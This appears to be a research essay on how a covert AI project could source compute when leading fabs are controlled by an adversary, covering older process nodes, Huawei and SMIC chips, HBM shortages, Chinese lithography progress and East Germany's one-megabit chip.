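New chips could still be useful for work that the project can check. For example, new chips in an isolated room could generate answers to programming problems, while old chips tested the answers and discarded the bad ones. The final training run and the tests of whether the new model is trustworthy are much harder to check, so the project should keep its old chips for those.

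## How much can chips made on older processes do?

If people still ran the older factories, a project could make new chips on an older process, avoiding the adversary's best factories and much of the risk of backdoors. These chips would be slower than an H100 and use more electricity for the same work, but they can train large models. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 on Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm chip. China now makes AI accelerators at about 7 nm without EUV. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is 22 times the covert project's middle requirement of 40,000 H100e, though a good part of it relies on foreign components.

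### What a smaller node provides

A denser process fits more arithmetic units onto a die of the same size. Smaller transistors also switch faster and use less energy each time. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM that argues for making AI chips at 12 nm, gives these estimates relative to a 12 nm process:

| | 12 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm | 3 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of the same circuit | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
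| Delay | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Power | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Price of a wafer | 1.00 | 1.69 | 2.11 | 2.62 |
| Cost of a transistor | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Designers can't have the full gains in speed and power at once. According to a summary of a 2020 report by CSET, a 5 nm chip runs 15% faster than a 7 nm chip at the same power, or uses 30% less power at the same speed. The table's power figures fit this, but its delay figures imply that 5 nm is 45% faster, which looks optimistic.

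Multiplying the gains in area and speed suggests that a 5 nm die has about nine times the arithmetic speed of a 12 nm die of the same size. Real chips come close to that ratio, as the V100 is about as large as the H100 and has an eighth of its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The V100 also uses 3.4 times as much energy per operation, more than the 2.3 times in the table, because Nvidia also improved the design.

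Older chips are not much more expensive to make. CSET modelled what a foundry would have charged in 2020 for a large AI chip at each node:

| | 16/12 nm | 10 nm | 7 nm | 5 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of mass production | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2020 |
| Price per wafer | $3,984 | $5,992 | $9,346 | $16,988 |
| Price per chip | $331 | $274 | $233 | $238 |

These prices imply 71 chips per wafer at 5 nm and only 12 at 16/12 nm, but the older wafer was cheap enough that each chip cost only 40% more. The prices are out of date and come from a time when 5 nm was brand new. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* covers an analysis by Milind Shah of Google, who found that the cost of 100 million transistors has been flat or rising since 28 nm. *Defying Moore* estimates that the cost halves between 12 nm and 3 nm, with most of the drop by 7 nm. On any of these estimates, the main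 drawback of using older chips is having to power, connect and hide more of them.

### Is the gap really only 2.9 times?

*Defying Moore* estimates that moving from 12 nm to 3 nm speeds up typical AI work by at most 2.9 times, much less than the gain in arithmetic speed. The reason is that a chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory, and faster arithmetic does not shorten the wait. The model divides a chip's running time into work limited by memory bandwidth, work limited by computation, and work limited by latency (small delays that extra arithmetic units do little to reduce):

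speedup = 1 / (bandwidth share / its speedup + compute share / its speedup + latency share / its speedup)

For large language models, the article uses shares of 0.26, 0.64 and 0.10. It assumes that both chips have the same memory, so the bandwidth speedup is 1. A 3 nm die has 6.7 times as much room for arithmetic and runs 2.165 times faster, which makes the compute speedup 14.5. For latency, the article tries several powers of the gain in area. The square root of 6.7 is about 2.6, so:

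1 / (0.26 / 1 + 0.64 / 14.5 + 0.10 / 2.6) ≈ 2.9

Memory accounts for most of that result. Even if all other work took no time, the speedup could not exceed 1/0.26, or 3.8. Removing the optimistic gain in clock speed lowers the result only to 2.5.

Changing the assumptions about memory and the shares has a much larger effect:

| Assumption | 3 nm speedup over 12 nm |
|---|---|
| The article's figures | 2.9 |
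| Shares measured on a V100 running BERT, an early language model | 3.2 |
| The 12 nm chip has half the memory bandwidth | 4.7 |
| The article's shares describe the 3 nm chip | 9.8 |
| Only computation limits the work | 14.5 |

The fourth row points to a possible error in the article. The formula needs shares of the running time on the older chip, but the article says that it calculated the 64% for a hypothetical 3 nm chip. A job that spends 64% of its time on arithmetic there would spend far more of it on arithmetic at 12 nm. Taking the shares that way, the job would run longer on the 12 nm chip by a factor of:

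0.26 × 1 + 0.64 × 14.5 + 0.10 × 2.6 ≈ 9.8

The V100 is a 12 nm chip, so the shares measured on it suit the formula, and using them brings the result back to 3.2. But BERT is tiny by current standards, and the 3.2 still assumes equal memory. The article tests its model by predicting how much faster Nvidia's 7 nm A100 is than the V100. The model does fairly well, with a predicted speedup of 2.3 times for BERT against a measured 2.1. The test uses the two chips' real memory bandwidths, which differ by a factor of 1.7, so it supports the formula but not the assumption that an older chip would have equally good memory.

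Large training runs fall somewhere between the two extremes. Developers train on large batches of text partly to keep the arithmetic units busy, which makes computation more of a limit than it was for BERT. Yet the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run on Nvidia's B300s that reached only 21% of the chips' peak speed, so those chips spent much of their time on something other than useful arithmetic. The B300 belongs to TSMC's 5 nm family. If arithmetic took 21% of the time, and everything else took equally long on a 12 nm chip, the 12 nm chip would need:

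0.21 × 9 + 0.79 ≈ 2.7 times as long

With Dean's figure of 40% utilisation, the factor would be 4.2. Both results are probably too low, because chips rarely reach their peak speed even when nothing else slows them down. For large training runs, a 12 nm chip is probably between three and nine times slower than a 5 nm chip of the same size. The low end of that range requires modern memory and fast networks. A covert project might have neither, so it should plan on its chips being nine times slower.

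### A better design for an old process

The other half of *Defying Moore* proposes a 12 nm chip, called Galileo, that would make up for its slower transistors by wasting less time. GPUs handle many kinds of work and use a lot of area and energy to move data. Galileo would leave out circuits that AI doesn't need, and its cores would send data to the cores that need it without waiting for a request.

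In simulations, a version of Galileo with a 498 mm² die trained models 2.2 times as fast as an A100, which has a much larger die. An 830 mm² version, about the largest die a lithography machine can print in one piece, was 1.1 times as fast as an H100 on average. It was slower than the H100 at training BERT, the test most like training a large language model. The article attributes this to the H100's use of 8-bit arithmetic, which a 12 nm chip could also adopt.

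Nobody has built Galileo. Its larger version would peak at 590 trillion 16-bit operations a second, nearly five times the V100's peak, on the same node and a die of about the same size. Galileo's faster clock accounts for less than half of the difference on a logarithmic scale, and the rest depends on software estimates of area and power. The simulations also cover only single chips, whereas a large training run needs thousands working together. Galileo would have 32 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 2 billion parameters at the usual 16 bytes each, so the project would have to split a large model among many chips. A specialised design could well beat a V100, but the project would be unwise to count on matching the H100 with 12 nm chips.

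### Huawei's chips

Huawei's Ascend accelerators are an example of AI chips made without EUV. SMIC makes the newest series, the Ascend 950, on an immersion DUV process called N+3. Epoch AI puts the density of N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of the TSMC process for Nvidia's next generation of chips. TechInsights, which found N+3 in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip, reports in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* that the process is also significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

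The Ascend 950DT, the version with the fastest memory, is about half as fast as the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic and has similar memory bandwidth. The H100 came out in 2022, so Huawei is about four years behind. Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960. It has moved the first version up three quarters, to early 2027, according to Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). Epoch AI expects most of the gain to come from larger dies or more dies per package, because SMIC's process will barely improve in the meantime.

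The power estimates in *Defying Moore* imply that a 7 nm chip uses about 1.4 times as much electricity per operation as a 5 nm chip of the same design. A large system of weaker chips uses still more electricity because it needs more switches and optical links. Huawei's next system connects up to 8,192 chips, whereas Nvidia's standard rack connects 72. Connecting so many chips helps Huawei make up for their slowness, but it would be a poor fit for a covert project that wanted to scatter its hardware.

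SMIC also loses many chips to defects. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the share of dies without one is:

yield = exp(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit of area and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI works through an example in which 70% of 137 mm² phone chips are good. With the same number of defects per unit of area, the yield would be 12% for an 800 mm² die and 35% for a 400 mm² one. That is probably why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 mm² in its previous chip, the Ascend 910C, to two of about 400 mm² in the 950. The 70% is only an illustration, but reported yields for other Chinese AI chips are also low. About one in five of the dies that SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese designer, is good, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*.

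Even so, the covert project would need only a small share of SMIC's capacity. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 mm². At yields of 20–35%, the 80,000 Ascend 950s that equal 40,000 H100s would take between 3,200 and 5,600 wafers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC will be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, so the order would take two or three days of its output. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a much lower figure from Nikkei, fewer than 20,000 wafers for all of China. If that is also a monthly figure, the order would take five to eight days of the country's output. The low requirement of 1,500 H100e would need only 120 to 210 wafers.

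### Why memory limits production

SMIC can make more computing dies than Huawei can find memory for. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. Using Epoch AI's speeds for each chip, they divide roughly as follows:

| Chip | Units | H100e | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 | Ordinary low-power memory |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 | Stockpiled or smuggled HBM |
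| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The total of 880,000 H100e is less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia. The 910C is also weak evidence for what SMIC can do, since TSMC made many of its computing dies. Only 120,000 H100e come from chips that combine Chinese-made dies with Chinese-made HBM.

HBM is hard to make because the manufacturer has to thin memory dies, stack them, and connect them with thousands of fine vertical wires. One bad die or connection can ruin a stack. China stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks before US export controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is increasing its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to an expected 100,000 in 2028. CEIAS's *Where China’s AI chip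 supply chain stands in 2026* (2026) puts CXMT three to four years behind the world's leading memory companies. The shortage has already affected prices. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and blamed a tight supply of components, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

A covert project would need much less memory than Huawei does. The smaller version of the 950DT has four HBM stacks, so 80,000 of them would use 320,000 stacks, or about 2.5% of China's old stockpile. Epoch AI's estimate of the HBM smuggled in 2026 would be enough for the same number of chips. Epoch AI calls this estimate highly speculative, and it relies partly on unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

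The project could also use chips without HBM, like Huawei's 950PR. The 950PR has the same computing die as the 950DT but only 1.6 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with 4 for the 950DT. If a training job spent 26% of its time limited by bandwidth on the 950DT, it would take at least 39% longer on the 950PR. That slowdown is tolerable for a project that can't get HBM, because ordinary memory has thousands of innocent uses and many more sellers. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of running a model when it processes its input, and has published no plans to use such memory in later generations.

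### Can these chips train large models?

Early attempts to train models on Huawei's Ascend chips had mixed results. Huawei reported in *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) that a model it trained on about 6,000 Ascends, at 30% utilisation, performed comparably to DeepSeek-R1. But when DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, it could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and it went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI attributes much of the difficulty to Huawei's software, which is far less mature than Nvidia's. In June 2026, Feng still described Chinese chipmakers as successful at running models but struggling with training (*Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance*).

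Larger runs have since succeeded. Reuters' *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips* reports that the food delivery company Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 from scratch on 50,000 Chinese chips. The model uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token, and it was trained on 35 trillion tokens. Training therefore took about 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times DeepSeek-R1's total but a fiftieth of Grok 4's. In Meituan's own tests, LongCat-2.0 scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

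Meituan did not name the chipmaker. According to xyzlabs in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, many people infer that the chips were similar to the Ascend 910C. If so, some of their dies may have come from TSMC.

The chips may also have done less work than their specifications suggest. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the description published with the model, says training took "millions of accelerator-days". At 40% utilisation, H100s could do 10²⁵ FLOP in about 290,000 chip-days. Even if "millions" means only two million, each Chinese chip did about a seventh of an H100's work. The comparison is rough, because it leaves out some of the computation for very long documents, and Meituan may have counted interrupted or experimental runs. Still, a project that counted an Ascend as half an H100 could get less computation than it planned for.

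More companies are now training models on Huawei's chips. In November 2026, China Telecom released Xing4.1-Preview, a 285-billion-parameter model that it trained on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, according to Radar Digital's *China Telecom trains 285B AI with Huawei chips* (2026). Its researchers changed the model's design to suit the hardware. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) suggests that DeepSeek is ready to try training on Ascend chips again. But most leading Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia's chips for training and use Chinese ones mainly to run the finished models.

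All of these teams could ask the chipmaker for help and work in the open. A covert project with its own chip would also have to write its own software, without thousands of outside users to find the bugs. Copying an existing design would let it use that design's software, which might be worth more than any improvement in the hardware.

### Who would make the chips?

The world has several hundred chip fabs, but most of them make memory, sensors, power electronics or logic chips at 28 nm and above. About half a dozen companies have made logic chips at 16 nm or below in significant quantities: TSMC, Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries, UMC and SMIC. Together they probably have roughly two or three dozen suitable fabs. Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, is also moving into advanced production.

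At Level 1, the adversary would already be inside TSMC, Samsung and Intel, and could probably take over their older fabs easily. That would leave GlobalFoundries, UMC, SMIC and Hua Hong, none of which needs EUV to make 12 nm chips. The adversary would not see their customers' designs or their order books, so a project could place an order through an ordinary company, much as somebody apparently did for Huawei at TSMC. If a manager or government were willing to help, the project might not need the deception.

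Engineers at the fab would still recognise an AI accelerator, because it is a very large die covered in repeated blocks of arithmetic circuits. Making it secretly would also require spare capacity. Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) reports high utilisation across China's foundries, so secret wafers would probably delay another customer's. A customer who paid for a product with a plausible purpose, such as a network processor, would attract less attention than an insider who tried to hide the wafers.

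At Level 2 the adversary owns these fabs too, and this route closes. It could also close at Level 1 if the adversary gained control of a supplier that the older fabs depend on:

- Design software comes mostly from Cadence and Synopsys, which could refuse a licence or quietly alter the program. A project could keep an old copy offline, but it would also need the fab's current design rules and ready-made circuits for connecting to memory.
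- A mask maker receives the pattern for every layer of the chip. An adversary that controlled the mask shop could recognise an accelerator before the fab had printed a single wafer.
- Samsung makes HBM as well as leading-edge logic, so a Level 1 adversary would probably start with one of the world's three large HBM makers. The other two, SK Hynix and Micron, use EUV machines for their newest memory, which would give the adversary some power over them.
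- Advanced packaging is mostly in TSMC's hands, but Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have decades of experience with simpler packaging. A chip with ordinary memory would need less of the difficult kind.

The adversary could also withhold spare parts for older lithography machines, which ASML still services. China's attempts to make its own machines are part of the longer effort to rebuild the industry.

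Huawei's success is weak evidence of what a small group could do alone, because Huawei had government backing, a huge home market and years in which to buy foreign parts. But it does support working with an independent state at Level 1, since a country that makes hundreds of thousands of H100e a year could spare 40,000. The state could also let people inspect the chips and the factory, so the project would not have to trust hardware from the adversary.

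### Forty thousand H100e from an older fab

The table compares three ways of meeting the middle requirement. The figures for the H100 and the 12 nm chip assume 800 mm² dies and a mature process with one defect per 10 cm², which gives about 29 good dies per wafer. The electricity estimates start from Dean's 1.3 kilowatts per H100e and follow the power estimates in *Defying Moore*.

| | 5 nm (H100) | About 7 nm (Ascend 950) | 12 nm |
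|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 40,000 | 80,000 | 360,000 |
| Wafers | 1,400 | 3,200–5,600 | 12,400 |
| Electricity | 52 MW | 74 MW | 121 MW |
| Extra electricity | – | 22 MW | 69 MW |

At 12 nm, a fab would have to set aside about 1,000 wafers a month for a year. At CSET's 2020 price, those 12,400 wafers would cost about $50 million, compared with $2 billion for 40,000 smuggled H100s at the highest reported price. Memory, packaging and design would add a great deal to the $50 million.

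Running 360,000 chips would be much harder than buying them. If they failed as often as the chips in Meta's large clusters, a failure would interrupt training about every five minutes. If each had four HBM stacks, as the V100 does, they would need 1.4 million stacks, more than four times as many as the Ascends. A design as inefficient as the V100 would also raise power use to about 180 megawatts. If memory and networks were good enough to shrink the gap to the 2.7 times calculated earlier, about 110,000 chips could do the same training, still more than twice as many as LongCat-2.0 used.

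The low requirement looks far more manageable at 12 nm. It would take 13,500 chips from fewer than 500 wafers and about 4.5 megawatts of electricity instead of 2. Those chips could do most of their work separately, generating training data and running agents, so slow connections between them would matter less.

Time may be the larger obstacle for a project that designs its own chip. *Defying Moore* gives 18 months as the typical time from a chip's first detailed description to a working sample, and the main production run could take another six months. At its recent growth rate, the world's stock of AI chips would grow nearly sevenfold in those two years. A project that could use a finished design, such as one of Huawei's, would avoid most of the delay.

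## How long does it take a state to rebuild chipmaking under embargo?

China is the best test case, but its effort is unfinished. If it moves at ASML's pace, it will make 7 nm chips in volume on its own lithography machines in the mid-2030s, and leading-edge chips near 2040. It may get there sooner, because it can copy a finished product and has more funding than ASML had. But no country has yet rebuilt advanced chipmaking without foreign machines or parts. At Level 2, where the adversary owns every fab, a covert project would have to do so with far fewer people than China's effort has.

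### What an EUV machine does

Lithography is the main obstacle. Chinese companies sell etching and deposition tools in quantity, but they make about five advanced lithography machines a year against ASML's 130, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Chinese producers also have less than 1% of the market for the photoresists that DUV machines need, according to the AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, therefore slightly overstates the case by calling lithography the one part of chipmaking that China has never managed to replace.

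An EUV machine prints a layer in these steps:

1. A nozzle releases droplets of molten tin into a vacuum chamber, up to 50,000 a second.
2. A powerful laser hits each droplet and turns it into plasma, a gas of charged particles, at about 200,000°C. In ASML's newest light source, two earlier pulses flatten and prepare the droplet, according to a forum post on SemiWiki.
3. The plasma gives off EUV light, and a curved mirror collects it.
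4. More mirrors direct the light onto the mask. Glass and air both absorb EUV, so the machine can't use lenses and has to work in a vacuum.
5. The mask reflects the pattern, and further mirrors shrink it and project it onto the wafer.
6. The wafer moves so that the machine can print the next chip, in line with the layers already there.

The mirrors are especially hard to copy. The German company Carl Zeiss makes them for ASML, and each takes months to make and align, as Jacobs explains in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*. A complete machine has more than 100,000 components from thousands of suppliers.

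ASML mainly assembles those components, according to Chinese chip executives quoted in TrendForce's *"China's ASML" by 2030?* (2026). Zeiss makes the EUV optics in a subsidiary that works only with ASML, and ASML owns 24.9% of it. ASML bought the light-source maker Cymer in 2013, and it contractually bars its core suppliers from selling EUV components to anyone else. A rival therefore has to replicate the suppliers' technology as well as ASML's.

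### From prototype to production

ASML and its partners took 23 years to get from the start of commercial EUV development to 5 nm chips. The AI Futures Project gives the main dates:

| Year | Step |
|---|---|
| 1997 | A consortium begins commercial development; ASML joins in 1999 |
| 2006–2008 | ASML ships demonstration machines |
| 2010 | ASML has its first full prototype |
| 2017 | ASML ships its first machine for high-volume production |
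| 2019 | Samsung and TSMC use EUV commercially, at 7 nm |
| 2020 | TSMC makes 5 nm chips with EUV |

More than half of that time came after the first demonstration machines, as ASML worked to make machines reliable and fast enough for factories to use profitably. Nikon and Canon never got that far with EUV, though both had decades of experience in lithography.

ASML also had help from its customers TSMC, Intel and Samsung, which invested in the company to keep the work going. TSMC's engineers worked so closely with ASML's that the TSMC director in charge of EUV called them "one team". A toolmaker learns what is wrong with its machine by watching a capable fab use it on real wafers. A country with no such fab would have to build one while developing the machine, and would often be unable to tell whether the machine or another step had ruined a wafer.

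### China's secret prototype

In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV lithography machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen, finishing it early that year. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and can generate EUV light, but it had not made a working chip by the time of the report. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic. Both dates are for the first working chips, and commercial production would come later.

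The project had support that only a large state can give. It is part of a six-year national programme in which Huawei coordinates companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers, according to StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*. Recruiters offered specialists from abroad signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan (up to $700,000). About 100 young engineers take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and try to reproduce them, while cameras record each step.

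The prototype still needed foreign parts and people. The builders used components from old ASML, Nikon and Canon machines, some of which they bought at online auctions. Former ASML engineers worked there under false names, and one of them recognised old colleagues who were also using false names. People in the project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without these engineers' knowledge.

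A research institute in Changchun got EUV light working in an optical system in early 2025, but Jacobs reports that the institute's optics are still less accurate and consistent than Zeiss's.

News since then has not changed the outlook much. In August 2026, James still described the machine as a prototype that had produced no chips. In October, a senior Huawei executive, Richard Yu, confirmed that China was working on its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month, the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that produces just over 15 watts. The company says that 90% of the components are Chinese and that it needs another three to five years to bring the source to market, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's current sources produce about 600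 watts, and in February ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt source.

South Korean specialists were unimpressed. Ahn Jin-ho, a professor at Hanyang University who works on EUV, suggested that such announcements may be partly meant to persuade the US to drop its export controls (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). State-backed researchers also need results to show their funders. Ahn pointed out that a Korean company could truthfully claim to have made an EUV source and printed a pattern with it, but that this would mean little for commercial production. South Korean researchers may be inclined to doubt Chinese progress because their country's companies compete with China's, but the 15-watt figure supports their doubts.

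### Home-grown immersion machines

China has made more progress with immersion DUV, which can make chips down to about 7 nm. The first company to try, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), was founded in 2002 to build DUV machines. It had a prototype for 90 nm chips in 2011 but has sold almost no DUV machines since. A second company, Yuliangsheng, was founded around 2022 and has links to Huawei. By September 2025, SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's 28 nm machine.

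On 28 July 2026 Reuters reported that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV chipmaking tools. A little-known state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, leads the work and has taken in teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, according to Potkin, in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says*. The company has registered capital of 7 billion yuan, about $1 billion. The plan, which the news site The Information first reported, was for about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

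Later reports give somewhat higher figures:

- On 30 July, DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines and that fabs were testing them.
- In September the Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng would make 12 machines by the end of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026).
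- In November SMEE said that over 90% of the key components in its machines for making chips were Chinese, and that the machines were moving into volume production. This comes from DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026).

These are probably not three separate production lines. Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address in Shanghai, so the five machines and the 12 may overlap.

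The 90% figure is also a poor measure of how independent the machines are, because a lithography machine is useless without a good lens, however many of its other parts are Chinese. Yuliangsheng reportedly uses projection lenses from Zeiss. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML, and the Financial Times's sources suggested the lenses may come from the second-hand market. That market can supply a dozen machines, but probably not a hundred a year. Huawei has invested in Chinese makers of lenses and light sources to fill this gap.

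### What the forecasts count

The AI Futures Project published its forecast in June 2026, a month before the news about Aishengna. It measures how long a step took the first time, and adds that to the date when China began the same step:

year China arrives = year China began + years the same step took before

The forecast estimates China's progress from the history of lithography in two ways. The first applies the whole industry's timeline to China. For example, 30 years passed between the first DUV research machine in 1988 and TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018, so adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. The second matches China's best current machines with the ASML machines they most resemble. The forecast matches Yuliangsheng's 28 nm machine of 2025 with ASML's machines of 2007, after which ASML needed another 8 to 11 years to reach 7 nm. It matches the Shenzhen EUV prototype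 with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008.

| Method | 7 nm chips with Chinese immersion DUV | 5 nm chips with Chinese EUV |
|---|---|---|
| Whole industry | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Most similar ASML machine | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

Both columns refer to large-scale commercial use, not a first working chip. The ranges agree fairly well, but all are based mainly on ASML's history. If followers generally move faster than pioneers, all four ranges are too late.

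China's record so far does not show that it develops DUV machines faster than the pioneers did. By the forecast's dates, the pioneers took 19 years to get from the first DUV research machine to the machines of 2007. China took 23 years to get from SMEE's founding to a similar machine. But Yuliangsheng had a machine in testing about three years after it was founded, although it had foreign lenses and could draw on SMEE's work. China may therefore have been slow on average because its effort was weak for two decades, which is no longer the case.

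The Swiss bank UBS looks more optimistic about DUV. In September 2026 it estimated that China could produce immersion DUV machines in high volume in two to five years, but thought EUV unlikely within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). UBS put China roughly where ASML was in 2004, and based its estimate partly on a surge in Chinese patents for light sources and lasers.

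That comparison is hard to reconcile with the two-to-five-year estimate if the goal is 7 nm. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018, 14 years after 2004, and the same interval would put China's equivalent at 2040. UBS is presumably forecasting less demanding machines, such as those for 28 nm chips. If so, both forecasts could be right, and there could be many Chinese-made immersion machines by 2030 but few that can make 7 nm AI accelerators.

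ASML's chief executive said in 2024 that China was 10 to 15 years behind. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones by 2030. As the AI Futures Project points out, ASML's EUV machines were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019, so even if Patel is right, China could wait many more years for commercial EUV machines.

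### Does the July news refute the forecast?

The news suggests that China is slightly ahead of schedule, but even its plan for 2027 would cover less than half of the DUV machines its fabs have been buying. China imported about 180 of them between 2021 and 2024, or 45 a year. Sterling reports in *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* that ASML shipped 131 immersion DUV machines in 2025. Five machines would be 4% of that total, 12 would be 9%, and 20 would be 15%.

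The new machines are also designed for 28 nm. JPMorgan's analysts wrote that yield, overlay (how exactly each layer lines up with the one below), throughput and reliability over thousands of wafers are what matter in a factory. None of these figures is public for the Chinese machines. The chipmakers testing them still rely on ASML, and the Financial Times reports that they are trying the new machines on simpler chips first.

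The AI Futures Project expected China to have a production lithography machine in 2027 about as good as the one ASML shipped in 2009. No outsider has confirmed that China's 2026 machines are already that good, but if they are, China is a year early. ASML and TSMC took six to nine years from 2009 to reach 7 nm. At the same pace, China would reach 7 nm with its own machines in 2032–2035 rather than 2033–2036.

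Stronger evidence against the forecast would be SMIC installing dozens of these machines and using them for its most advanced layers. Export controls have made that more likely. A fab that can buy from ASML loses money by choosing a worse machine, but the US Congress is debating a bill that could stop the remaining sales of immersion machines to China, which would leave Chinese fabs able to buy them only from Chinese suppliers.

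### How much could AI speed this up?

Neither forecast gives a number for it. The AI Futures Project discusses the subject at some length and calls it a large source of uncertainty. TrendForce's account of the UBS estimate doesn't mention it.

AI could clearly help with part of the work. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, and coding agents can already write and test software. Better simulations could replace some experiments, and automated laboratories could run the rest faster. But somebody still has to polish a mirror, install it, print a wafer and find out what went wrong. If a share s of the remaining work is physical and AI can't speed it up, and AI makes everything else a times faster, then:

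time with AI = time without AI × (s + (1 − s) / a)

Suppose that without AI, China would need 11 more years, until 2037, which is the early end of the EUV forecast. If half of the work is physical and AI does the other half ten times faster, the work takes about six years and ends around 2032. If four-fifths is physical, it takes about nine years and ends around 2035. These shares are guesses, and robots could lower them. The forecast's dates are probably too late for a state with strong AI, perhaps by several years, but success by 2028 would still be surprising.

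A different kind of light source could also save time. Researchers linked to Tsinghua University want to make EUV light with a particle accelerator and have reportedly received funding for a test site. The idea is at an early stage, and it would be hard to use in a hidden project because a particle accelerator needs a large building and a lot of power.

### East Germany's one-megabit chip

East Germany, a much smaller state, tried to rebuild its chipmaking in the 1970s and 1980s while Western countries restricted sales of advanced technology to the Eastern Bloc. *On the way to world class* (Marotz 2014) reports that East Germany's leaders learned in 1977 that their electronics industry was up to nine years behind the best in the world. The country's machine tools, a major export, were losing customers because their electronics were out of date.

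East Germany's government put billions into microelectronics between 1977 and 1989. The secret police, the Stasi, obtained embargoed hardware and software in the West, along with the know-how to run production and train specialists, according to the archive site Stasi-Mediathek.

In February 1986 East Germany's Politburo decided to make a memory chip that could hold one megabit, or about a million ones and zeros. Engineers had access to chip designs from Siemens and Toshiba, but these didn't suit East German equipment, so they had to make their own. Two state companies, Carl Zeiss Jena and Elektromat Dresden, developed much of the production equipment, including machines for drawing patterns with electron beams and for etching with ions, according to Jungle World.

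On 12 September 1988, a little over two and a half years after the decision, engineers presented the chip to the East German leader, Erich Honecker. It worked, but the research centre in Dresden made it only in small quantities, and each one would have cost about 100 times as much as its Western equivalent. Toshiba had been mass-producing one-megabit chips for two years and was developing a four-megabit one. In October 1990, East Germany became part of West Germany.

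This failed as industrial policy because it was meant to produce cheap electronics for export. Price would matter much less to a covert project. It matters more to such a project that a small country could produce a working copy within three years of deciding to, but only with its own optics company, a national budget and an intelligence service that bought banned equipment.

The chip was also far simpler than anything the project needs. It would take about 640,000 of them to match the memory of one H100. East Germany's own toolmakers could build much of the equipment for a chip like that, but no single country today makes every important part of an EUV machine.

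A covert project would face the same problem that made the Siemens and Toshiba designs unusable. A chip design is fitted to one factory's process, so stealing the design files for an H100 would not let a different fab make H100s.

### An industry or a single batch?

The forecasts are about supplying an entire industry, but a covert project needs only one batch. At 5 nm, the middle requirement of 40,000 H100e would take about 1,400 wafers in a mature fab. Even bad lithography machines could print that many wafers quickly.

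ASML expects each of its EUV machines to process around 330 wafers an hour by the end of the decade, according to TrendForce's *ASML Reportedly Demonstrates EUV Light Source That Could Lift Chip Output 50%* (2026), helped by the 1,000-watt light source. If speed were simply proportional to power, a 15-watt source like Langdao Silex's would allow:

330 × 15 / 1,000 ≈ 5 wafers an hour

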